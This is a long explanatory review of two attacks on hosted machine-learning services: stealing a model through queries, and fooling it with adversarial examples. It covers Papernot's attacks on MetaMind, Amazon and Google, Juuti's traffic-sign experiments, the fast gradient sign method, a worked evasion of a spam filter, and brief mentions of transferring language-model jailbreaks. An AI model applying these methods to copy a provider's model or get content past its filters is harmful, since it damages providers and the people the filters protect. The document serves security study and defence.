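# Stealing a deployed machine-learning model and fooling it: two threats to a service provider and how they interact

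## The two threats and how each is measured

Many organisations sell access to a machine-learning model without handing over the model. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, an email or a question, over the internet and gets the model's answer. The organisation that runs the model is the *provider*, the model is the *target model*, and one input together with its answer is a *query*.

Two attacks threaten such a service. In *model extraction*, also known as model stealing, an attacker sends queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the target model. The other attack uses *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make a model answer wrongly. For example, a spammer might change a few words in a message to get it past a filter. Extraction breaches the model's confidentiality, and adversarial examples breach the integrity of its answers.

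The two attacks have a common history. An attacker who wants to fool a hidden model can practise on a copy first, and some methods for fooling a model also make it easier to copy. This does not mean that either attack needs the other, and a provider that assumes so may work on the wrong defence.

### What a provider keeps secret and what its answers reveal

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, surveyed more than 100 papers on stealing models and preventing it. They attribute the rise of pay-per-query services to the large datasets, expert knowledge and great deal of computing needed to train a good model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run such platforms. The customer sees inputs and outputs, but the provider usually doesn't reveal the model's architecture (for a neural network, the number, size and type of its layers) or its parameters (the numbers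 set by training). Some platforms withhold these even from a customer who trained the model there.

A provider's model can be worth a lot. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model with 340 million parameters that cost about $61,000 for a single training run, and adds that finding a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final run. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), current law protects models as trade secrets, so a provider has no legal means of protecting its ownership once the model leaks.

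Every answer reveals something about the model, and how much depends on the form of the answer. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of detail for a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The provider may return only the most likely label ("cat"), that label with a confidence score, the few most likely labels with their scores, or the scores for all classes. At the most detailed level, it returns the logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores. Some services also return an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer.

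A language model's interface returns text, but it may also expose the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and the time each answer takes, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language-model services. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that interfaces usually give probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens. Zhou and colleagues report that providers restricted access to token probabilities after researchers used them to recover some of the parameters of commercial models.

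Almost anyone with an account can attempt extraction, because it doesn't require a break-in. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists what an attacker needs: an endpoint that accepts queries, a way to construct valid inputs, a large enough query budget, answers to observe, and a computer on which to fit the copy. It also notes that scores and logits carry more information per query than labels alone, so extraction takes fewer queries when the service returns them, although labels can be enough for an attacker who can send more queries.

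### Confidentiality, integrity and the attacker's motives

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to perform poorly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants. It classifies model extraction under "privacy compromise", but notes that the traditional cybersecurity term is confidentiality. "Confidentiality" is clearer here because the secret belongs to the provider, and extraction need not involve any customer's personal data.

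For a classifier, a wrong answer is a wrong label. A language model often has no single correct answer, so Zhou and colleagues define its integrity by the provider's policy, under which the model should refuse certain requests and rank the developer's instructions above the user's. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply with a request it should refuse, and is the nearest counterpart to an adversarial example on a photograph.

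The EU's AI Act also treats the two threats as distinct. The European Commission's summary of the Act's security rule for high-risk systems, *Article 15*, lists adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches separately. The rule applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

Separate as they are in law, both attacks can start from the same foothold. In NIST's classification, query access is the capability behind model extraction and also behind *black-box* deception, in which the attacker sees only the model's answers. A *white-box* attacker also has the parameters and can compute anything that follows from them. (NIST's own definition is wider and includes the training data.)

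Jagielski and colleagues name two motives for extracting a model. The first is theft, which saves the attacker the money that the provider spent on the model. The second is reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. That attack may target the integrity of the original model's answers or the privacy of its training data, for example by testing whether a particular record was part of it. The copy helps because the attacker has its parameters and can study it white-box without sending the provider more queries.

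In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) describe nearly the same pair from the owner's side. They give two reasons for keeping a model secret: it may be a business advantage, and an attacker may use a stolen model to create adversarial examples that also fool the original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still describes extraction as either theft of intellectual property or a step towards other attacks.

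These two reasons for secrecy are not equally firm. A copy can cost the provider revenue whether or not anybody ever attacks with it. The security reason needs a further premise, namely that the attacker has no comparably good place to rehearse. Juuti and colleagues themselves call secrecy a partial mitigation, which they recommend because no defence stops all adversarial examples. Any model on which an attacker builds adversarial examples is a *surrogate*. A copy of the target is one kind of surrogate, but a model that anyone can download is another, and if the downloaded model works about as well, secrecy does little to prevent deception. (Many papers use "surrogate" for copies only, along with "substitute", "knockoff" and "clone".)

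Copying a model's behaviour is often legitimate. Engineers routinely train a small "student" network on the outputs of a large "teacher" to get a model that has similar abilities but needs less computation, a technique called *distillation*. Extraction by training uses the same technique without the provider's permission or access to the teacher's internals.

### Four measures

Attackers want different things from a copy, so no single number measures how good a copy is. Let f be the target model, g the copy, and y the correct answer for an input x. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

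| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (1/N) Σ 1{g(xᵢ) = yᵢ} | The share of N test inputs that the copy answers correctly |
| Agreement, or fidelity | (1/N) Σ 1{g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)} | The share on which the copy gives the target's answer, right or wrong |
| Functional equivalence | g(x) = f(x) for every possible x | Agreement without exception |
| Transfer rate | (1/M) Σ 1{f(x′ⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ)} | Of M altered inputs x′ that fool the copy, the share that also fool the target |

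Accuracy and agreement measure different things whenever the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target and the copy each answer 90 of 100 test inputs correctly. If they fail on the same ten inputs and give the same wrong answers, they agree on all 100. If they fail on entirely different inputs, they agree on only 80. Either copy would serve a thief who wants a working product equally well, and one that corrected the target's errors would serve better. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as the thief's goal, and they consider it the easiest goal to reach.

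Agreement matters more for reconnaissance, where the target's mistakes are part of what the attacker wants to learn. A percentage for agreement means little unless the reader knows which inputs the researchers used to measure it. Juuti and colleagues measure it once on held-out inputs from the task, such as images of digits, and once on random points from the whole input space, most of which look like noise. An attacker who plans to use adversarial examples cares about a third set, slightly altered versions of real inputs.

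Functional equivalence, where the stolen model behaves exactly like the target, removes that ambiguity. It is the most an attacker can establish through queries, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In many neural networks, for example, doubling the weights and bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it changes none of the model's answers.

An attacker who wants to fool the model ultimately needs a high transfer rate, which can be measured for two kinds of attack. A *non-targeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if f(x′) equals a wrong class the attacker chose in advance. Targeted success is the stricter test because, for example, the model must mistake a stop sign for a particular speed limit sign rather than for any other sign.

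A copy that behaves like the target should share its weak points, and Jagielski and colleagues argue that higher agreement lets more adversarial examples transfer. But agreement does not fully determine the transfer rate. In experiments by Juuti and colleagues, labels alone were enough to train a copy with accurate predictions, while full scores improved transfer. Oliynyk and colleagues, who reviewed attacks on image classifiers in 2025, found that many papers on fooling black-box models report only the transfer rate, so readers cannot tell whether the copies would also have been useful as stolen models.

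### How an attacker builds an adversarial example

The standard method uses the loss L, a number that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. L is small when the model confidently gives the correct answer and large when it does not. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make L large.

To do so efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss, written ∇L. This is a list with one entry for each feature of the input (for an image, each pixel), and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that feature increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry and taking one step:

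x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The *fast gradient sign* step adds ε to every feature whose entry in the loss gradient is positive and subtracts ε from every feature whose entry is negative. No feature changes by more than ε, so a person may not notice the difference when ε is small. A targeted attack uses the loss for the chosen wrong class instead and steps the opposite way, which makes that class more likely. Later methods divide the step into many smaller ones and recompute the gradient after each.

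Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small changes matter. If the model has n features and its weights have average size m, the step changes the total by ε·m·n. With 1,000 features, an average weight of 1 and a step of 0.01, the total moves by 10. Each change is tiny, but they all move the total in the same direction. In one of their tests, a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. A step of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

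They also discuss an earlier finding that the same adversarial example often fools several models, even models with different architectures or training data. Most black-box deception relies on this. They again attribute the finding to the models' roughly linear behaviour. As a remedy, they tried *adversarial training*, in which the model trains on adversarial examples along with ordinary inputs. For one type of network, this reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

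A black-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradient exactly because they don't have its parameters. They can compute the gradient on a surrogate model instead and hope that the resulting adversarial input also fools the target. Or they can estimate the target's gradient without any copy of the model, by querying the target with slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs.

### A filter with two features

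A small example shows how much of a copy each attacker needs. Suppose a provider runs a filter that computes two numbers, x1 and x2, from each message and blocks the message when

2·x1 + x2 − 4 > 0.

The provider keeps the formula secret but returns the value of its left-hand side as a score. The attacker knows only that the score is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The attacker can copy the model with three queries. For the input (0,0), the model returns −4, which is the constant. For (1,0), it returns −2, so the weight of x1 is −2 − (−4) = 2. For (0,1), it returns −3, so the weight of x2 is −3 − (−4) = 1. The attacker now has a functionally equivalent copy and, in this simple case, the exact parameters.

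If the provider had returned only "pass" or "block", the same three queries would all have returned "pass" and revealed very little. The attacker would have had to search for the boundary, for instance by repeatedly halving the interval between an input that passes and one that the filter blocks. Starting from an interval of length 8, ten halvings along each axis locate the boundary to within 0.01, so the attacker needs about 20 queries to learn roughly what three revealed with the fuller output. The attacker still wouldn't know the scale of the weights, because 4·x1 + 2·x2 − 8 blocks exactly the same messages.

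A message at (2,2) has a score of 2, so the filter blocks it. An attacker with the exact copy can find the nearest point on the boundary, (1.2, 1.6), and move the message just beyond it so that it passes. The change has a length of about 0.89, and no shorter change would work.

The attacker might instead have a copy with the wrong weights and constant, x1 + x2 − 3. If messages were spread evenly over the square from 0 to 4 in both features, this copy would agree with the target on about 91% of them. It also blocks (2,2), with a score of 1. The correct answer is "block", so the loss rises as the score falls, and the fast gradient sign step subtracts the same amount from both features. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives (1.5, 1.5), which lies exactly on the copy's boundary, but the target's score there is still 0.5, so the message stays blocked. Subtracting 0.7 gives (1.3, 1.3), where the message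 gets past both models because the copy's score is −0.4 and the target's is −0.1.

The exact copy is useful both to an attacker who wants to steal the model and to one who wants to fool it. The wrong copy is a poor product because it misclassifies about one message in eleven, but an attacker can still use it to fool the target. The attack then uses a change of 0.99, where 0.89 would have been enough. It works because the copy's weights have the same signs as the target's, so the copy gives the right direction for the change. The attacker makes up for the misplaced boundary by going a little further than the copy requires.

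This tolerance has limits. The function x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.5 also blocks (2,2), but its second weight has the wrong sign, so its step lowers x1 and raises x2. After a step of 0.7 the target's score is still 1.3, and the message would pass only after a step of more than 2. In a neural network the gradient also varies with the input, so a surrogate's gradient may point the right way for some inputs and the wrong way for others. A longer step can make up for a worse surrogate, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing the ε used.

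### Four combinations

Theft and deception can occur separately or together. An attacker may want only a copy of the model. For example, a company that trains a cheaper language model on the answers of a competitor's model wants that model's abilities and does not need to fool it.

An attacker can also fool a model without stealing it. Zhou and colleagues describe jailbreaks in which the attacker optimises a string of text on openly available models and then sends it to a closed one. The attack can work even though the closed model's parameters stay secret.

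An attacker may also steal a model in order to fool it, which Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites as an early example the 2017 work of Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, who trained a substitute on a service's answers and used it to craft adversarial examples against the service. The two-feature filter suggests that such a substitute can be fairly crude.

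In the fourth case, the attacker instead uses techniques for fooling a model to help steal it. Juuti and colleagues point out that Papernot's method creates new queries with the fast gradient sign step, which moves known inputs towards the current copy's boundary. The attacker then has the target label the results. When the provider returns only labels, they usually match the copy's predictions for inputs far from any boundary but are more likely to differ for inputs near one. Each difference shows the attacker where the copy needs correcting.

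## A rough copy is enough to mislead: the attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues fooled image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the labels that the classifiers returned. Their 2017 conference paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, presents this as the first practical attack on a remotely hosted neural network by someone who knows neither its internals nor its training data.

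Earlier attacks needed the target's parameters or a large labelled dataset for training a surrogate. Papernot and colleagues instead queried the target and used its outputs as labels. Their two copies of the MetaMind model correctly classified only 67% and 81% of handwritten digits, yet most of the adversarial examples made using them also fooled the original.

### Growing a training set from a few images

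An attacker cannot copy a classifier by querying it on every possible input. An image with M pixels, each with K possible values, can take K^M forms. Random inputs are no help either. When Papernot and colleagues queried a target with random noise, the resulting copies failed to learn the task. They therefore started from a few realistic images and grew the set in rounds:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit, and choose an architecture that suits the task.
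2. Ask the target for the label of every image in the set.
3. Train the copy from scratch on the labelled images.
4. For every image x in the set, create a new image x + λ·sign(J) and add it to the set.
5. Return to step 2 with the larger set.

The formula in step 4 uses the copy's *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each class score changes as each pixel changes. J is the row for the class that the target assigned to x, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The attacker computes J on the copy, so they need to query the target only for the new image's label. Papernot and colleagues call the procedure *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*. It puts new images where the copy's output changes fastest, because the attacker most needs to know how the target behaves there.

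A positive λ raises the copy's score for the assigned class. A negative λ lowers that score and moves the image towards the copy's boundary, which is how Juuti and colleagues describe the method. Papernot and colleagues got better copies by switching the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels past black or white, where clipping cancels the change.

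In the two-feature filter from the previous section, a step can expose an error in the rough copy. The target blocks a message when 2·x1 + x2 − 4 > 0, and the copy uses x1 + x2 − 3 instead. Both block the message (1, 3). A step with λ = −0.4 moves it to (0.6, 2.6), which the copy still blocks with a score of 0.2. The target's score there is −0.2, so it lets the message pass, and the attacker has found an error that the next round of training can correct.

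Each round doubles the set, because every image produces one more. Running ρ rounds on n seed images takes n·2^ρ queries, so 100 seed images require 6,400 queries for six rounds and 102,400 for ten. A provider might notice that many queries, and they would be expensive for an attacker who has to pay for them.

In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) limit the growth in queries with *reservoir sampling*, which draws a fixed number of items from a list. After the first σ rounds, the attacker extends only κ images per round. To choose them, the attacker starts with the first κ images in the set, then goes through the rest in order, using the i-th image to replace a random one of the κ chosen so far with probability κ/i. Every image is equally likely to be selected. For n seeds and ρ rounds, the total falls to n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ) queries.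 With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, that is 3,600 queries after ten rounds.

Reservoir sampling saves queries but reduces how often the copy agrees with the target. When the target was a neural network that the researchers had trained themselves, the basic method produced a copy that gave the target's label on 78.01% of test images. Alternating the sign of λ raised agreement to 89.28%, and adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%.

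### MetaMind

MetaMind offered an online service that trained neural networks on customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. After 36 hours, the service gave them access to a classifier with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. The service returned only labels and did not disclose the classifier's architecture or parameters.

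The attackers trained one copy from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They then altered 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, using ε = 0.3 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Seed set | Accuracy of the copy | Altered images that the target misread |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 trackpad digits | 67.00% | 78.72% |

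The second copy would make a poor product. It must also have disagreed with the target often. If the target misread about 5% of the test images, the two models could have agreed on at most 67% + 5% = 72% of them. An attacker could still use this copy to fool the target almost as often as with the better one. The trackpad digits also show that the attacker does not need seed images from the dataset used to build the target.

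The best result, a rate of 84.24%, should be paired with 9,600 queries rather than the 6,400 given in the preprint abstract of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). The 6,400 comes from a calculation in the text, 100 × 2^6, which fits the trackpad seeds. The copy that reached 84.24% started from 150 images, and 150 × 2^6 is 9,600. The published abstract no longer gives a query count. Even 9,600 is less than a fifth of the number of training images MetaMind's service had.

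The attack was non-targeted, and the attacker had little control over which wrong label the target gave. As ε grew, the target labelled most of the altered images as 4 or 8. At ε = 0.25, it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s, so an attacker could not rely on this method to turn a 3 into a 7.

The size of the change matters even more. A step of ε = 0.3 shifts every pixel by 30% of the range from black to white. Papernot and colleagues argue that people can still recognise the digit, but this does not mean that the change would go unnoticed. They also tested the attack on a target they had trained themselves, using a copy with the same architecture. The altered images fooled the target 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25, about 76% at 0.4 and 85.22% at 0.5. They do not report how often random changes of the same size fool the target, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the copy's gradient.

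### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google also ran services that trained classifiers on uploaded data, but did not promise to use neural networks. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images to both services. Amazon's classifier was 92.17% accurate and Google's was 92% accurate. Amazon also returned confidence scores, but the researchers used only the labels.

They trained two kinds of copy, a neural network and a logistic regression, starting each from 100 test images. A logistic regression computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and turns the sums into probabilities. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered images that each service's classifier misread at ε = 0.3.

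| Queries | Amazon, neural-network copy | Amazon, logistic-regression copy | Google, neural-network copy | Google, logistic-regression copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with alternating steps and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

With the simpler copy, 800 queries were enough to mislead Amazon's classifier on 96.19% of the images and Google's on 88.94%. These figures include the roughly 8% of images that each classifier would have misread anyway.

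Amazon's documentation later showed that its service trained a logistic regression, which helps to explain why the logistic-regression copy was well ahead of the neural-network copy at 800 queries. Logistic regressions are also easy to mislead. In the companion paper, Papernot and colleagues trained five logistic regressions on separate parts of MNIST and found that more than 94% of the adversarial examples built on one also fooled another. Between neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. In a second comparison, across different kinds of model, the neural network was the hardest to mislead. It misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they were built on. Amazon's 96.19% therefore cannot be generalized to services that now run large neural networks.

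The researchers trained the models in those comparisons separately on labelled digits. None was a copy of another, yet the examples still transferred. The attacks on the three services therefore show that an attacker can use queries to make up for missing training data, but not that an attacker who already has such data needs to query the target.

The attacks were realistic in that the researchers couldn't see inside the classifiers, but the other conditions were favourable. The classifiers belonged to the researchers' own accounts, they knew the training data, and the task was to sort small images into ten classes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* did not attack a classifier that a company had built for its own business. All the models worked directly on pixels, whereas many older security filters work on features designed by people. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*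 (2026) still describes transfer from neural networks to such systems as critically underexplored.

### Does a more accurate copy mislead better?

For a second test, Papernot and colleagues trained their own target to sort colour images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. They made two copies from 1,000 seed images each, both 71.42% accurate, and a third from 500 seeds that was 60.12% accurate. At ε = 0.3, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images fooled the target. The least accurate copy did at least as well as the other two, so they concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

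Three copies are weak evidence for that conclusion. They also required many labels. By the doubling formula, 1,000 seeds and six rounds require 64,000 labels, more than the 35,000 images the researchers had used to train the target.

In another experiment in the same paper, Papernot and colleagues made nine copies of a digit classifier from the same 150 seed images. The copies had different architectures, varying mainly in their convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The transfer rates are for ε = 0.4.

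| Copy | Architecture | Accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same as the target | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| F | Two convolutional layers, one other hidden layer | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| G | Two convolutional layers only | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| M | One convolutional layer, different type of neuron after it | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| L | One convolutional layer, wider layers after it | 75.43% | 65.95% |
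| H | One convolutional layer | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| I | No convolutional layers | 71.25% | 43.48% |
| K | No convolutional layers, wider | 70.75% | 54.45% |
| J | No convolutional layers, one hidden layer fewer than K | 68.99% | 47.03% |

Across all nine copies, accuracy and transfer rise together, with a correlation of about 0.88, which appears to be the opposite of the traffic-sign result. This correlation depends on copy A, which has the target's architecture, and on I, J and K, which lack its convolutional layers. Among the other five, the correlation is about −0.26 and the transfer rates all lie between 61% and 66%. With so few copies, that is no evidence of a relationship. A likely explanation is that similarity to the target improves both accuracy and transfer, and that a few extra points of accuracy do little by themselves.

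The architecture also matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. Leaving out the convolutional layers lowered the transfer rate by 7 to 22 percentage points compared with the five middle copies. But an attacker would be unlikely to leave them out for images, because convolutional networks were already the standard.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

If the loss gradients of the copy and the target have the same sign at every pixel of an image, the fast gradient sign step produces the same adversarial example for both. In an appendix, Papernot and colleagues therefore compared the signs for 10,000 test images. Two random sets of signs match at a given pixel about half the time. The signs for the copy and its target matched more often in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and the match rate rose as the copy went through more rounds of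 training.

The matches were far from complete, as the scale for the share of matching signs on the published maps ends at 0.64. A modest majority can still be enough. Suppose all pixels have equal weight and 60% of the signs match. The 40% that point the wrong way cancel 40% that point the right way, which leaves 20% of the effect an attacker would achieve with the target's own gradient. Added up over hundreds of pixels, that may carry the image across the boundary, particularly if ε is large.

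Papernot and colleagues also tested statistically whether the signs of copy and target were independent, and rejected independence for all nine copies. The test shows that the signs are related but doesn't measure how much this helps the attacker. Copy A, for example, had the lowest test score but the highest transfer rate.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea into a formula. Suppose the attacker moves an input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the change is small, or the target's loss is close to linear, then

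increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · R · S.

S, the length of the target's gradient, measures how sensitive the target is. R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way, which gives the attack its full white-box effect, and 0 when they are at right angles, which gives it no effect.

In the two-feature filter, the target's weights are (2, 1) and the rough copy's are (1, 1), so R ≈ 0.95. An attacker who follows the copy's gradient must move the message at (2, 2) by 0.94 to get it past the target, compared with 0.89 for an attacker who has the exact weights. For the surrogate with weights (1, −0.5), R is 0.6 and the distance grows to 1.49.

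Demontis and colleagues also measure a third factor, which depends only on the surrogate. This is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same kind of data. A complicated surrogate may have many accidental dips and peaks in its loss. An attack that climbs one of these peaks fools the surrogate, but the target probably has no peak in the same place. Simpler models have smoother losses and usually made better surrogates in the experiments.

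Accuracy is not a factor in this account. To test the account, Demontis and colleagues trained simple and complex versions of each type of model, choosing settings that gave similar accuracies. The surrogate's complexity still affected how well attacks transferred. This supports the weaker reading of Papernot's claim, that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well attacks built on a surrogate will fool the target. Accuracy is still relevant, because there is no reason to expect a model that has learned nothing about the task to share the target's gradient.

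The same experiments suggest that an attacker may not need to steal anything. For digits, Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogates on 5,900 images and the targets on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the targets. A surrogate's gradient can align with the target's simply because both models learned the same task.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason for this alignment. It defines a feature as a number computed from the input, and calls it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is *robust* if it remains useful after an attacker alters the input within the permitted limits. A *non-robust* feature helps with ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label with a change that people may not see. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a model uses both kinds.

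They tested this by altering training images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them a wrong class, then labelling each image with that class. To a person, the new dataset looked mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new model on these images, and it classified unaltered test images well, so the small changes must have contained real information about the classes. Two models trained separately on the same task are likely to pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that manipulates those features affects both.

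The experiment is strong evidence that such features exist, but it does not show that every adversarial example uses them. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples built without non-robust features. Their account is compatible with the formula of Demontis and colleagues, since shared features would make the two gradients point in similar directions.

Recent work focuses more on the particular pair of models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related architectures, such as a smaller and a larger network of the same family, and attributes it to their learning very similar features. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) examines systems that detect manipulated media. It finds that for one attack, transfer depended more on the surrogate and target sharing an underlying network, while for another it depended more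 on shared pretraining and training data. The study did not measure gradients, so its explanation in terms of shared weaknesses remains an interpretation. It also cautions that a low transfer rate may reflect a badly matched surrogate rather than a robust target.

### Hiding the target's gradient

If transfer depends on a gradient, a provider might try to deny attackers a useful one, a defence Papernot and colleagues call *gradient masking*. The provider makes the model's output almost flat around ordinary inputs, so the gradient there is close to zero or points in no useful direction. However, the decision boundary may still be close to those inputs, and attackers can locate it from the model's labels. A copy trained on those labels can have a normal gradient that attackers can follow across the boundary.

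One such defence is *defensive distillation*, which trains a model on the probabilities that an earlier model produced. On digits, it stopped the fast gradient sign attack when the researchers used the target's own gradient, but the attack succeeded at every defence setting they tried when they used a copy's gradient.

Adversarial training gave a more mixed result. The researchers trained one digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and another on examples with ε = 0.3, and attacked each directly and through a copy.

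| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success with the target's gradient | Success with the copy's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Attacks on the classifier with the weaker training worked better when the attacker used a copy than when they used the target's own parameters. A provider that assumed white-box attacks were the worst case, and tested this model only with them, would have overestimated its resistance. Training on larger changes helped against both kinds of attack, at least when the attacker's changes were no larger than those used in training.

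Google's service gave customers no control over training, so the researchers could not apply the defence properly. In the companion paper, they instead added adversarial examples to the uploaded data and had the service train a new classifier. Its accuracy on ordinary digits was 91.25%, but images altered using a new neural-network copy misled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six. The researchers suspect that the service used a type of model too simple to learn from the added examples, though Google had not disclosed the type.

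## The copy that works best and the copy that misleads best: traffic signs and digits

Papernot and colleagues had only a few copies to compare when judging whether a better copy also produces adversarial examples that fool the target more often. Juuti and colleagues tested this more directly by copying the same targets in several ways and scoring each copy on how well it reproduced the target's answers and how often its adversarial examples fooled the target. For traffic signs, the method whose copy best reproduced the target's answers was a poor choice for an attacker who wanted the target to give a particular wrong answer.

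Few studies measure both how well a copy works and how well it misleads. Of the 47 papers on stealing image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported a transfer rate. Those rates can't be compared because the maximum change allowed, ε, ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Juuti's figures can be compared because one team measured them all with the same ε.

### The same copies, scored twice

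The targets were two image classifiers, one for MNIST digits with 98% accuracy and one for German traffic signs from the GTSRB collection with 95% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues had also used both collections. The attacker knew the target's architecture and started with ten real images per class, or 100 digits and 430 signs. The attacker then generated synthetic images from these, bringing the total to 102,400 queries for digits and about 110,000 for signs.

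GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken from different distances. Juuti and colleagues kept all photographs of a sign in the same part of the data, so they never tested a copy on a sign that the attacker already had photographs of. They say that Papernot and colleagues did not take this precaution.

Their agreement figure is an F-score averaged over the classes, which gives rare signs the same weight as common ones, so it is not exactly the share of images on which the copy and the target agree. To measure targeted transfer, they made nine adversarial examples from each of the attacker's real images, each aimed at a different wrong class, with ε = 64/255, or about 0.25.

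They also measured how often random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones fooled the target, a check missing from the attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google. On digits, random changes fooled the target 7.5% of the time and produced a chosen wrong class 1.0% of the time. With a copy made by Papernot's method, one fast gradient sign step raised these rates to 24.4% and 8.3%, and eleven smaller steps raised them to 57.4% and 12.2%. Most of the effect therefore came from the copy's gradient, not the size of the change. They give no such baseline for traffic signs.

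| Target | Attacker's queries | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Real images only | 82.9% | 6.5% |
| Digits | Papernot's method | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| Digits | Steps towards random classes | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Signs | Real images only | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Signs | Papernot's method | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Signs | Steps towards random classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Signs | Random colour changes | 62.5% | 27.5% |

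Agreement and targeted transfer rise together on digits but not on signs. For signs, the copy made with colour changes agrees with the target far more than the copy made by Papernot's method, but it is worse at steering the target to a chosen class. Using steps towards random classes instead of colour changes lowers agreement by about 15 points and triples targeted transfer.

Some of the improvement over Papernot's method comes from better training rather than better queries. Papernot and colleagues fixed the learning rate and the number of passes through the data in advance. Juuti and colleagues chose both by cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the seed images, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating which fifth is held out. With the same 100 labelled digits and no synthetic queries, cross-validation raised agreement from 40.0% to 82.9%. The chosen settings worked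 at least as well as the target's own, so a provider gains little by keeping its settings secret.

### Why the two methods pull apart

The colour method picks a random change for each colour channel (red, green and blue) and applies it to every pixel, without using the copy's gradient. The result looks roughly like the same sign in different light. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the method works because the contrast of the photographs varies a lot, and the colour changes help to reduce the difference between the attacker's few images and the target's training data. The copy then learns how the target classifies ordinary photographs, which the agreement score measures.

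The other method picks a wrong class at random and moves the image in several small steps that make the current copy more likely to predict that class. Papernot's version only moves the image away from its own class, so it tends to move toward the nearest other class each time. In a two-dimensional illustration by Juuti and colleagues, the new points from Papernot's version soon overlapped, and the attacker learned nothing more about the target from them. Choosing the class at random spreads the queries over the boundaries with many classes.

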